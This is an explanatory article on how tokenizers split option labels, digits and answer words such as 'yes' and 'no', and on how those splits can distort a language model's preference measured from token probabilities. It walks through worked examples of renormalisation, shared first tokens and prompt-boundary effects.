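# How tokenizers split option labels and answer words, and when this changes a language model's apparent choice

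## How a preferred option is read from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token, or unit of text, that could come next. Researchers use these probabilities to measure what a model would choose. They give the model a question with listed options, such as two investments, and compare the probabilities of the options' labels ("A" or "B") or wording ("Yes" or "No"). A single run gives the model's choice and, unlike a single written reply, a measure of its strength. The method assumes that the probability of one string represents the probability of the answer it expresses. This can fail because tokens are often neither whole words nor single letters, different models split text into tokens differently, and most answers can be written in more than one way.

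People increasingly give language models decisions that involve trade-offs, and several recent studies have examined the preferences models bring to them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between portfolios and estimated each model's risk aversion. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports forced choices between tasks by 20 models. The models had to carry out the tasks they picked, and they tended to avoid tedious ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model that prefers one outcome to another still does so when the preferred outcome improves, and found many cases where it did not. All of these studies compare models, so they need a way of reading answers that works equally well on each one.

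### Tokens and spaces

A token is a unit of text that a model reads and predicts. It may be a word, part of a word, a character, or a space with letters attached. Each model has a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens from a finite list called the vocabulary. Meister (2026) points out in *TokEval* that the vocabulary could consist of single characters or bytes, but texts would then become very long sequences that take a lot of computation to process. Most models therefore use pieces between a character and a word in size, and the most common way of choosing them is byte-pair encoding (BPE).

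BPE began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data. The procedure starts with single characters and a symbol for the end of a word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In the paper's toy example, where the text is "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it joins "r" to the end-of-word symbol, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the "r" that ends a word. After these four merges, the vocabulary holds eleven initial symbols and four merged ones, and the tokenizer splits "lower", which is not in the text, into "low" and "er". Sennrich and colleagues used up to 89,500 merges for real translation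 systems. Because the most frequent pairs are merged, a common answer word usually gets its own token while a rare one stays in pieces. Tokenizers trained on different texts may therefore give different words their own tokens.

Before any merging, modern tokenizers split text into chunks at word boundaries, spaces and punctuation, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries (*LLBPE*, 2026). GPT-style tokenizers usually attach a single space to the word after it, and *Pruned BPE* (2026) follows the same convention. The letter A after a space is therefore a leading-space token, "_A" (the underscore stands for the space), while A at the start of a line is the token "A". The two tokens have separate vocabulary entries, so a model has to learn from its training text that they are the same letter.

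*SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes tokenizer software that replaces each space with a visible symbol, the Unicode character U+2581, and then treats that symbol like any other character. For example, it splits "Hello world." into "Hello", "_wor", "ld" and ".", where the underscore stands for the symbol. The symbol can also be a token by itself, as in one of the splits the software samples for "New York", which begins with "_", "N", "e" and "w". So a space and the letter after it may be one token in one model and two in another. Tokenizers can also differ within a model family. Meta's Llama 1 and 2 used SentencePiece with BPE, but Llama 3 switched to a larger GPT-style vocabulary, in which merging starts from bytes.

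### From scores to probabilities

At each position in a text the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a temperature approaching zero concentrates them on the top token. For example, if τ = 1 and the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Evaluators mostly work with the natural logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities, which are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The probability of a string of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it, so the string's log-probability is the sum of its tokens'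 log-probabilities. At τ = 1, the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits, whatever else the vocabulary contains, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Buchanan and Foster relate this arithmetic to economic models of choice. Sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding random noise from a particular distribution to every logit and taking the token with the highest total. Economists have long used the same rule to model human choice, with a hidden "utility" in place of the logit. Buchanan and Foster argue that the analyst can observe this utility directly in a language model. However, the equivalence applies to individual tokens, and an answer that can appear as either of two tokens has two logits. Buchanan and Foster therefore add the probabilities of "A" and "_A" wherever a tokenizer has both.

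### One forced choice from prompt to result

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how evaluators score multiple-choice questions, uses a chemistry question about the form silicon most often takes in nature. The prompt lists four options, A for metallic element, B for sulfide, C for fluoride and D for oxide, and ends with "Answer:". A preference question works the same way, except that no option is correct.

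The evaluator runs the model once on this prompt and obtains a probability for every token at the scored position, the point just after the prompt. The evaluator then looks up the four letters, choosing whether to read them with or without a leading space. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "_D" is token 423. The evaluator can end the prompt at the colon and read "_D", or add a space to the end of the prompt, as a separate token, and read "D". One argument for reading "D" is that it matches the label the model has just seen, since token 35 also stands in front of "Oxide" in the list of options. The argument for "_D" is that the tokenizer produces token 423 when it encodes the prompt and its answer together. Published practice is divided, and even Lighteval, an evaluation framework from the company Hugging Face, treats the space differently from one dataset to another. *Mind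 the Gap* reports tests in which the choice shifted accuracy by as much as 11%.

Suppose the evaluator reads the tokens with the leading space and finds probabilities of 0.12 for "_A", 0.03 for "_B", 0.06 for "_C" and 0.39 for "_D". These sum to 0.60, the option mass. Renormalisation divides each probability by that sum, which gives 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.65, and the evaluator records a choice of D with a strength of 65%. This keeps the options in the same order but hides the 0.40 that went to other tokens. Some of that may belong to tokens that begin a full sentence or a refusal, and some to token 35, which is the answer D without the space.

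Models often favour a particular label or position regardless of the option it holds, which also complicates preference studies. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio under both labels, Qwen 3 14B put nearly all of the label probability on one letter. They therefore showed each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds, which cancels any constant bias towards a letter.

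### Labels, answer texts and written replies

The silicon example uses label scoring, in which the prompt lists the options under letters and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters. In answer-text scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options' own words. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows both methods on a question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs. For label scoring, the prompt lists the four items, and the evaluator scores the strings "_A", "_B", "_C" and "_D". For answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores "_safety goggles", "_breathing mask", "_rubber gloves" and "_lead apron".

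Label scoring keeps the strings short and equal in length, but it works only if the model can connect each letter with the option beside it. The 49 research models that Schaeffer and Koyejo scored on both formats all performed at chance on letters. Answer-text scoring doesn't require this connection, but its strings differ in length and in how common their words are, and both differences affect probability for reasons largely unrelated to preference.

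Schaeffer and Koyejo also split an answer's negative log-probability into three terms. The format term comes from the probability of replying with one of the options at all, the decision term from the probability of picking this option among them, and the rendering term from the probability of expressing the pick in this exact string. In the silicon example, "_D" has a probability of 0.39, which gives a negative log-probability of 1.36 bits. The format term is 0.74 bits, since the four scored tokens hold 0.60 of the probability, and the decision term is 0.62 bits, since "_D" holds 0.65 of that. The rendering term is zero because the evaluator accepts only one string per option. A forced choice depends only on the decision term. If the model also gave some probability to "D" without the space, this method would count it as a failure to answer.

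The remaining approach is to let the model write its reply and find the choice in the text. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for seven models, some of which reason at length first, and counts only the final identifier. A good parser accepts "A", "Option A" and "I would go with A", so the exact form of the answer matters much less. The approach also works on commercial models whose logits outsiders cannot see. For most of these, Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities from repeated replies. But the approach takes more runs, and Ajayi and colleagues needed 20 for each pair of statements, ten in each order. They also left out replies that their parser could not interpret, which has much the same effect as renormalisation.

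Reading the first token and reading the full reply can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in models trained to follow instructions and found that the first token "heavily misrepresents" what the model then writes. The concern was greatest on sensitive topics, where a model may well refuse to answer.

### Comparing one model with another

A reading that misses part of the answer is mainly a problem when the missed part differs between models, and across model families it often does. Buchanan and Foster calculated the option mass, the share of next-token probability that falls on the option labels, for seven open-weight models, using one prompt and the letters A and B. It was above 0.999 for Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, but 0.902 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, even though they had counted the leading-space forms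 of the letters. The comparison still holds if the missing probability divides between the options in the same ratio as the rest, but if most of it belongs to one option, the evaluator may mistake a difference in how Llama and Qwen write their answers for a difference in disposition.

In psychological testing, a question shows differential item functioning when one group of respondents is more likely to give a particular answer than another group with the same underlying trait. Reading token probabilities can create this kind of distortion between models. Suppose models X and Y are asked whether they would rather take the long task, and both have the same disposition, with a total probability of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no" across all the ways of writing each answer. Model X puts 0.60 on "_Yes" and 0.40 on "_No". Model Y also puts 0.40 on "_No", but splits its "yes" evenly, with 0.30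 on "_Yes" and 0.30 on "_yes". An evaluator who reads only the capitalised forms records 60% "yes" for X. For Y, the evaluator renormalises 0.30 and 0.40 to 43% "yes" and 57% "no", and wrongly concludes that Y prefers the short task. The cause is surface-form competition, the division of one answer's probability among several strings.

Such a question violates measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) define in *Position*. A measurement is invariant if respondents with the same trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to, or F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the answer, ξ the trait and g the group. They argue that we can't assume invariance across language models, because developers train them on different data and to different degrees. Their argument concerns what models have learned, but differences in tokenizers and the spelling habits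 that go with them can also give two models different answer distributions when the trait is the same.

There is direct evidence that some questions suit some model families. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested for differential item functioning among the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks, then rescored the models on the half of the questions that showed the least of it. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped order, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than on random halves of the same size. On the fifth, WinoGrande, swaps were no more common than on random halves. Zheng and Yang do not claim to know why a question suits a family,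 so tokenization is only one possible cause. Although these questions had right answers, the result suggests that we should expect trouble in preference studies when two options or two models are close together.

An evaluator who sees a model choose A over B therefore needs to know when reading the probabilities of another form of the same answers would have changed the choice, and which corrections are valid if the reading is at fault. The valid corrections depend on whether the evaluator wants to predict what the model will write or compare its disposition with another model's.

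## How tokenizers split letters, numbers and answer words

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the tokenizer with the model, so an evaluator can check which forms of an answer are single tokens, and which options begin with the same token, before running the model. Tokenizers split letters, numbers and words differently, largely because of the rule that cuts text into chunks before merging.

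### The rule that comes before the merges

The source file *llama.cpp-prismml / src /llama-vocab.cpp*, from a program for running language models, contains a copy of Llama 3's rule. The rule splits text into chunks from left to right. It keeps a run of letters together with the one character before it, unless that character is a letter, a digit or a line break. It splits digits into groups of up to three, without attaching a space or any other character. It keeps a run of punctuation together with one space before it, and makes most remaining spaces separate chunks. GPT-3 and Qwen 2.5 use rules of the same type, according to Zai and Klampanos (2026).

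Because merges stay within chunks, the rule limits which tokens can exist. A space followed by "yes" is one chunk, so it can become the single token "_yes". A space followed by the digit 1 is two chunks, so Llama 3 has no token "_1", however often that string occurs in the training text.

A leading space can determine whether the first token of a bracketed label such as "(A)" contains the letter. If there is a space before the label, the opening bracket counts as punctuation and is grouped with the space, which gives three chunks: the space with the opening bracket, the letter, and the closing bracket. Without the space, the opening bracket is grouped with the letter, because a run of letters can include one character before it, and the chunks are "(A" and ")". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often began a reply with the single token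 "(A" or "(B".

### Letters

Plain capital letters are the easiest case. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that each letter from A to J is one token in five models with different tokenizers (Llama 3.2, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5). The study needed ten letters because one of its benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question.

Like letters with a leading space, lower-case letters usually have their own tokens. A model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside it, give some idea of how closely it relates these forms. *Mind the Gap* compares them for Llama 3.1 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The two forms of one letter, such as "D" and "_D", score about 0.6, while "D" and a different letter with a leading space score about 0.2. The model has learned that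 the two forms are related, but their embeddings are far from identical.

In the list of options, a punctuation mark normally follows each letter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, counts the tokens for many combinations of label and mark. A letter with a dot, a colon or a single bracket generally takes two tokens, one for the letter and one for the mark, while some other combinations take more. The difference affects the prompt, not the scored answer, and on several models accuracy differed only slightly between two-token and longer combinations.

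### Numbers

Tokenizers split numbers in two main ways. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 give every digit its own token, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 group several digits together. Newer versions of Qwen and OLMo have kept their methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that Qwen3 mostly splits numbers character by character, including the decimal point, and that Olmo3 mainly uses groups of three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), which lists the practices of several model families, reports that OpenAI's open-weight GPT models and the newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits.

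*IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining one or two digits at the end. The number 1000 therefore becomes "100" and "0", so it has the same first token as 100.

Most recent tokenizers make the space before a number a separate token, so evaluators don't have to choose between two versions of a numeric label, as they do with "D" and "_D". *Mind the Gap* notes that with numeric labels the last token is the same bare digit whether the space belongs to the prompt or to the answer.

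For commercial models, token counts may be the only evidence available to outsiders. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) uses Anthropic's counting service on two Claude models, building a forty-digit number one digit at a time. The count rises at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which fits a split into groups of three from the left. A space adds one token when it comes before a number or between a number and the next word, so "3333 pears" has one more token than "3333pears". Qwen 2.5 instead joins the space after a number to the next word. Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, and the same counts could also come from a split that changes as the number gets longer.

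### Answer words

Short answers such as "yes" and "no" are common enough to have several tokens each. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines a benchmark that asks models whether an object is present in an image. It lists eight tokens for the two answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, because each word comes with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. For example, "Yes" is token 8241 and "_Yes" is 3869, while "No" is 3782 and "_No" is 1939. An evaluator who scores one token for each answer leaves out six of the eight, as well as synonyms such as "sure".

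Casing matters more for longer words, since it can change the number of tokens as well as their identity. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows how five tokenizers split several words. "Running" is one token in all five, but "RUNNING" is one token in Gemma 2, two in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and three in Mistral. The mixed-case "RuNnInG" takes five tokens in every tokenizer. Abbreviating a word can also change its token count. In Qwen3 and Olmo3, the full names of the units mm, cm, km, mg and kg take two tokens each, while most other unit names and abbreviations take one.

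The table below combines these word splits with the number splits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives the token counts for 10 and 100, and the row for 1000 follows from the grouping rules above. A plus sign separates tokens. An underscore by itself is a space token, which the Mistral tokenizer adds when it encodes a number alone.

| String | Llama 3 | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
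|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | A |
| 10 | 10 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | _ + 1 + 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | _ + 1 + 0 + 0 |
| 1000 | 100 + 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | _ + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 |
| Running | Running | Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN + NING | RUN + NING | RUN + NING (Gemma 3); RUNNING (Gemma 2) | R + UN + NING |
| Unbelievably | Un + belie + vably | Un + belie + vably | Un + bel + iev + ably | Un + bel + iev + ably |
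| UNBELIEVABLY | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY (Gemma 3); UN + BEL + IEV + AB + LY (Gemma 2) | UN + B + EL + I + EV + AB + LY |

The four tokenizers split the capital letter and one common word the same way. They split numbers and rarer or capitalised words differently, so an evaluator who compares models on such answers is comparing token sequences of different lengths.

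### Options that begin with the same token

Many evaluators read only the probability of each option's first token. This works if the first tokens differ. If every option begins with the same space or bracket token, all the options receive the same probability, and the reading contains no information about the choice. Adding up the first-token probabilities doesn't reveal the problem, because a sum of 0.99 may only mean that the model is about to write a space.

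Guo and colleagues tested how often this happens by running only the tokenizers of 11 models on three sets of options, each written with a leading space. On all 11, "(A)" and "(B)" shared a first token, while "no" and "yes" had different first tokens. The numbers 1 to 5 shared a first token on seven models (three sizes of Qwen3, Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and SmolLM2) and had different first tokens on the other four (GPT-2 and three Flan models from Google).

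The results for letters and words are what most people would guess from the strings. Labels that open with the same bracket share a first token, while "no" and "yes" start with different ones. The same guess fails for numbers, because 1 and 2 are different characters but the same token comes before both. Guo and colleagues tested the rule that options have distinct first tokens whenever the characters after the space differ. Across 33 combinations of model and option set, the rule wrongly predicted distinct first tokens in seven, all of them numeric, and never wrongly predicted a shared one.

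The 11 models use only seven vocabularies, since the Qwen3 models share one and so do the Flan models. The numbers collide in five of the seven. The two exceptions, GPT-2's vocabulary and the Flan models', both date from 2019, so experience with older models is a poor guide to whether numbers collide in newer ones.

The way an evaluator encodes the options can also cause a collision. SentencePiece tokenizers often treat the start of a string as the start of a word and mark it. If an evaluator tokenizes "10", "30" and "50" separately, each may begin with this marker, even though the model would not produce it at that point in the text. This happened with Phi-3 and Mistral, the two SentencePiece models among Guo and colleagues' seven main models.

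Continuation encoding avoids this error. The evaluator tokenizes the prompt c and the option o together, checks that the result, tok(c + o), begins with the prompt's own tokens, tok(c), and takes the rest as the option's tokens. This check can fail when a prompt ends in "Answer:" and a space. Many tokenizers make that space a token when the prompt is tokenized alone, but merge it with the letter D into "_D" when the option follows. The boundary between prompt and option then falls inside a token. Guo and colleagues record no value in such cases.

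Even correctly encoded options can share a first token, depending on how the prompt ends. On Phi-3, the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 shared a first token in all six prompts that ended in a line break, but had different first tokens in the three that ended in "Out of 100 such readers, about" followed by a space. On the other six models, the options had different first tokens in all nine prompts. An evaluator who changes the end of a prompt therefore has to check the first tokens again.

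Moving the shared part into the prompt usually avoids a collision. If the prompt already ends with a space and an opening bracket, the next token can be "A" or "B". Another way is to score the whole option instead of its first token, by combining the probabilities of its tokens.

### Numbers from 1 to 1,000

Numeric options can begin with the same token even when no space or bracket is involved. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) studied how to get a model to choose from long numbered lists without writing a reply. They end the prompt with "Best answer: [" and score completions such as "7]" and "12]". The completions form a prefix tree, in which options that begin with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. Li and Wagle checked every number from 1 to 1,000 with five tokenizers and found three patterns.

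Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so "1]" is two tokens and "10]" is three. Both start with "1" and first differ at the second token, which is a closing bracket in one and a zero in the other. With K options, the longest label takes ⌊log₁₀ K⌋ + 2 tokens, which is five for a list of 1,000. The first token in such a list can only be a digit from 1 to 9. Of the 1,000 labels, 112 start with "1" (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199, and 1000), and 111 start with each of the other eight digits.

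Phi-4's tokenizer groups up to three digits, so every number up to 999 is a single token followed by the bracket. For these numbers, the tree is two tokens deep and the first token identifies the option. But 1000 again takes several tokens, and if the groups start from the left, as they do in Llama 3.1, it begins with the same token as 100.

Llama 2's SentencePiece tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen's does, but it adds a word-start token when it encodes a completion such as "1]" on its own. All 1,000 options then appear to begin with the same token. When the evaluator encodes the full string instead, the extra token disappears because the text before the number ends in a bracket, and the options form the same tree as they do with Qwen's tokenizer.

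All three cases need the closing bracket. Without it, option 1 is also the beginning of option 10, so the probability of "1" includes everything the model might write after that digit. The bracket marks where the number ends, so no option is the beginning of another.

Short scales can have this problem too. Suppose an evaluator asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and reads only the first token. On a Qwen model, the ratings 1 and 10 both begin with the token "1", so the evaluator can't distinguish strong dislike from strong approval. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "10" and avoids the problem, so the two models' ratings are not comparable. The scale of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 that Guo and colleagues used is safe on Qwen3 because each number starts with a different digit, but a scale that included both 10 and 15 would have the same problem.

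### Which tokens count as "A"

When Buchanan and Foster added up the forms of each label, they counted every token in the vocabulary whose text matches the label, ignoring case and white space. The number of matching tokens depends on the tokenizer, and sometimes on the letter.

| Tokenizer | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | Tokens for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
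| Qwen 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Buchanan and Foster give these tokens as numbers without the text, but readers can work out several of them. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35, so "A" is token 32. Lower-case "a" is token 64, 32 places after "A", as in ASCII. The list for A also contains token 264. GPT-style vocabularies begin with 256 single bytes and then number the merged tokens in the order training produced them, so 264 is the ninth merge. It is almost certainly a space followed by "a", one of the most frequent pairs in English text. The Qwen 3 list also contains 264.

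Two tokenizers can also have the same number of tokens for a letter but different kinds of token. Two of Gemma's six tokens for each letter seem to be raw bytes, which are used for characters that the vocabulary lacks. I infer this because their token IDs run consecutively from A to C and the upper-case and lower-case sets are 32 places apart. Qwen's six have no such duplicates and probably include forms with other white space in front, such as a tab.

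The rule therefore counts the English article "a" as option A, so any probability that the model gives to a phrase such as "a balanced portfolio" goes to A. B also has a lower-case token with a leading space, but "b" is not a word, and a model is unlikely to write it except as a label or an abbreviation.

The risk of mistaking the article "A" for the label A depends on the scored position. Buchanan and Foster's prompt ends with "I choose Option", after which an article would be odd. They also tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, so the article is unlikely to have affected their results much. The risk is greater at the start of a free reply, where matching only capital letters doesn't remove it because an article that opens a sentence is also capitalized. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*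 (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading records as a choice of A. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B opened some replies with phrases like "A clever question!", and they excluded these from their count of answer letters. The article and the label are the same token in this position, so only the text that follows distinguishes them.

Showing each pair twice with the labels swapped helps, but it doesn't fully correct the error. Suppose that in both orders a model gives a probability of 0.45 to the label of the option it prefers, 0.20 to the other label and 0.35 to a sentence beginning with the article "A", which the evaluator counts as the label A. When the preferred option is B, the evaluator finds 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and records the wrong choice. When the preferred option is A, the evaluator finds 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The log-odds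 in favour of the preferred option average 0.59 across the two orders, whereas the labels alone would give 0.81, so the measured preference is in the right direction but too weak.

Other labels and answers can also be ordinary words. In a list of ten options, the ninth label is I, which is also the first word of "I believe the answer is A". The answer "No" can also open a sentence such as "No single option is best". Labels such as C and D avoid this problem because they aren't English words.

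### What the vocabulary leaves open

For a given tokenizer, prompt and list of options, a researcher can determine exactly which forms are single tokens, which options share a first token, and whether the end of the prompt merges with the answer. These checks take little computation, and a failure in any of them is enough to reject a first-token reading before running the model.

The vocabulary doesn't show how much probability the model gives to each form. Ministral 3 has six tokens for A and five for B, but this favours A only if the model uses the extra one. A prompt may also make one form so likely that the others hardly matter. LLaVA-1.5-7B has eight tokens for "yes" and "no", but its replies to the 9,000 questions in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* began with only two of them, "_Yes" and "_No".

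## Computing the probability of an option from its tokens

A model's next-token probabilities don't include a single value for an option that takes several tokens, so the evaluator has to calculate the option's probability from those of its tokens. The result is the probability of one sequence of tokens, which can be far from the probability of the text if the prompt forces an unusual split or if the option is also the beginning of a longer option.

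### The chain rule for a label

Suppose an option o consists of the tokens y₁ to y_m and follows a prompt c. By the chain rule, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given everything before it:

log P(o | c) = Σ_i log P(y_i | c, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used this formula in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* to score models that labelled factual claims SUPPORTS or REFUTES. The tokenizer of their Llama models splits SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". The table gives invented probabilities for one claim.

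| Label | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | S: 0.45 | UPPORT: 0.80 | S: 0.95 | 0.342 |
| REFUTES | REF: 0.40 | UTES: 0.98 | none | 0.392 |

An evaluator who reads only the first token would record SUPPORTS, because "S" has a probability of 0.45 and "REF" has 0.40. But the model is more likely to write REFUTES (0.392) than SUPPORTS (0.342), because "S" can begin many other replies, while "REF" nearly always leads to REFUTES. De Lima and colleagues found rare cases in which the most likely first token did not begin the most likely full label. They used the full label and kept the first-token probabilities for auditing.

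A label's probability can't exceed that of its first token, since each further token multiplies it by at most one. This sometimes makes it possible to rank two labels before scoring all their tokens. If SUPPORTS as a whole had a probability of 0.41, REFUTES would have to be less probable, because its first token, "REF", has a probability of only 0.40.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions, which is to compute the sum for every option and pick the option with the largest. This takes at most one run of the model per option. A single-token option often doesn't need a separate run, because scoring any other option already produces the probability of every token in the vocabulary at the scored position.

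### Prompts that end inside a token

The chain rule needs the option's tokens as they would appear after the prompt, and tokenizing the option by itself doesn't always give them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, state the condition under which it does:

encode(c) + encode(o) = encode(c + o)

The plus sign joins two lists of tokens on the left and two strings on the right. Continuation encoding uses the right-hand side. The left-hand side forces a token boundary at the end of the prompt, where the tokenizer might not put one in ordinary text. A model is trained on text split in the tokenizer's usual way, so it may give an unusual split a very low probability even if the text is natural. This is the prompt boundary problem, which Xu and colleagues call the partial token problem.

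They demonstrate it on Llama 3.2 1B with a prompt that ends in "natural language processin" and the continuation "g". The usual split, with "_processing" as one token, gives the whole string a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸. The split forced by the prompt, with "g" as a separate token, gives 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵. The model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002 after "processin", because "processing" would have appeared in its training text as the single token "_processing".

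A space at the end of the prompt can have the same effect. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with GPT-2 and the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned "_one" a probability of 0.98. When the prompt ended with a space, the tokenizer made that space a separate token. The probability of "one" then fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation began with "ills".

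Vieira and colleagues say the problem exists whenever two continuations begin with the same text, such as a space, and moving that text into the prompt changes the ratio of their probabilities. A forced choice depends on this ratio. When the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the model has to produce "A" or "B" separately from the space, a split that many tokenizers would not make. If both labels lost the same fraction of their probability, renormalising would correct for the loss, but the losses can differ, and in the proverb the order of the two continuations reversed. This is the theoretical argument for reading "_D" in the dispute that *Mind the Gap* describes. It doesn't apply to numeric labels in Llama 3, whose tokenizer never joins a space to a digit.

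If the boundary does fall inside a token, the evaluator can still compare the options by scoring prompt and option as one string:

log P(o₁ | c) − log P(o₂ | c) ≈ log P(encode(c + o₁)) − log P(encode(c + o₂))

Both strings contain the same prompt, so its probability cancels. This gives the gap between the options, but computing the option mass also requires the prompt's probability.

English prompts are generally safe if they end with a complete word and no space, because tokenizers attach spaces to the word that follows. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that between 14% and 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. They asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. When the supplied text ended at a word boundary inside a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95% across the models and languages tested.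 In Chinese, the probability of the correct next token dropped by four orders of magnitude. Larger models did no better and often did worse. An evaluator who translates preference questions into Chinese therefore has to check whether each prompt ends inside a token.

Punctuation can cause the problem in English too. For example, a Llama 3 prompt that ends with an opening bracket after a line break may split a "(A" token in two.

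A missing separator can also distort the measured probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that the chat templates (the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation) of Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B leave out the separator that should precede the answer. In one test with numeric options, Mistral's most likely next token was an answer letter on 30 of 64 questions. When they added the separator, it was a letter on only one question and a digit on the other 63. On Falcon, adding the separator made the first token of a listed option the most likely on 63 of 64 questions.

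For written replies, a common remedy is token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model write that token's text again as part of a new token. The evaluation suite that Meister describes does this when a prompt ends where the tokenizer would not end a token. Removing one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", "_wor" and "l". When Vieira and colleagues removed the final "l", the model's most likely choice was to write "l" again, and it went on to produce "worlwide".

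### Options that begin other options

As "1" does with "10" in a numbered list without closing brackets, a shorter option absorbs the probability of any longer one that begins with the same tokens. Without a bracket, the evaluator can separate "2" from "20" and "23" by scoring the end of the reply:

P(answer is 2) = P("2") × P(end | "2")

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, needed this for a study of seven models in two economic games. In one version of each game, the model chose a whole number from 0 to 30, either to take from a shared resource or to contribute to a public good. The researchers measured how much more likely a number became when the prompt had already filled it in as the default. Where a tokenizer produced "23" as two tokens, they reconstructed its probability digit by digit:

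P(answer is 23) = P(first digit is 2) × P(second digit is 3 | first digit is 2)

They counted a single digit as an answer only if the model ended its reply there. Suppose a model gives "2" a probability of 0.50 as the first digit and "1" a probability of 0.40. After "2", it gives 0.60 to "3", 0.30 to "0" and 0.10 to the end of the reply. After "1", it gives 0.90 to "5". The answer 23 then has a probability of 0.30, 20 has 0.15, 2 has 0.05 and 15 has 0.36. An evaluator who took the first token as the answer would overestimate the probability of 2 by a factor of ten and miss that 15 is the most likely answer.

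Montero-Porras and colleagues requested only the five most likely tokens at each position. If the valid answers among those tokens had a total probability below 0.90, they excluded the case from analyses that needed the full distribution. Digit-by-digit reconstruction is also limited when the evaluator works from one written reply. A reply of "23" gives the probabilities of the second digit after "2" but not after "1", so computing the probability of "15" requires another run with "1" already in place.

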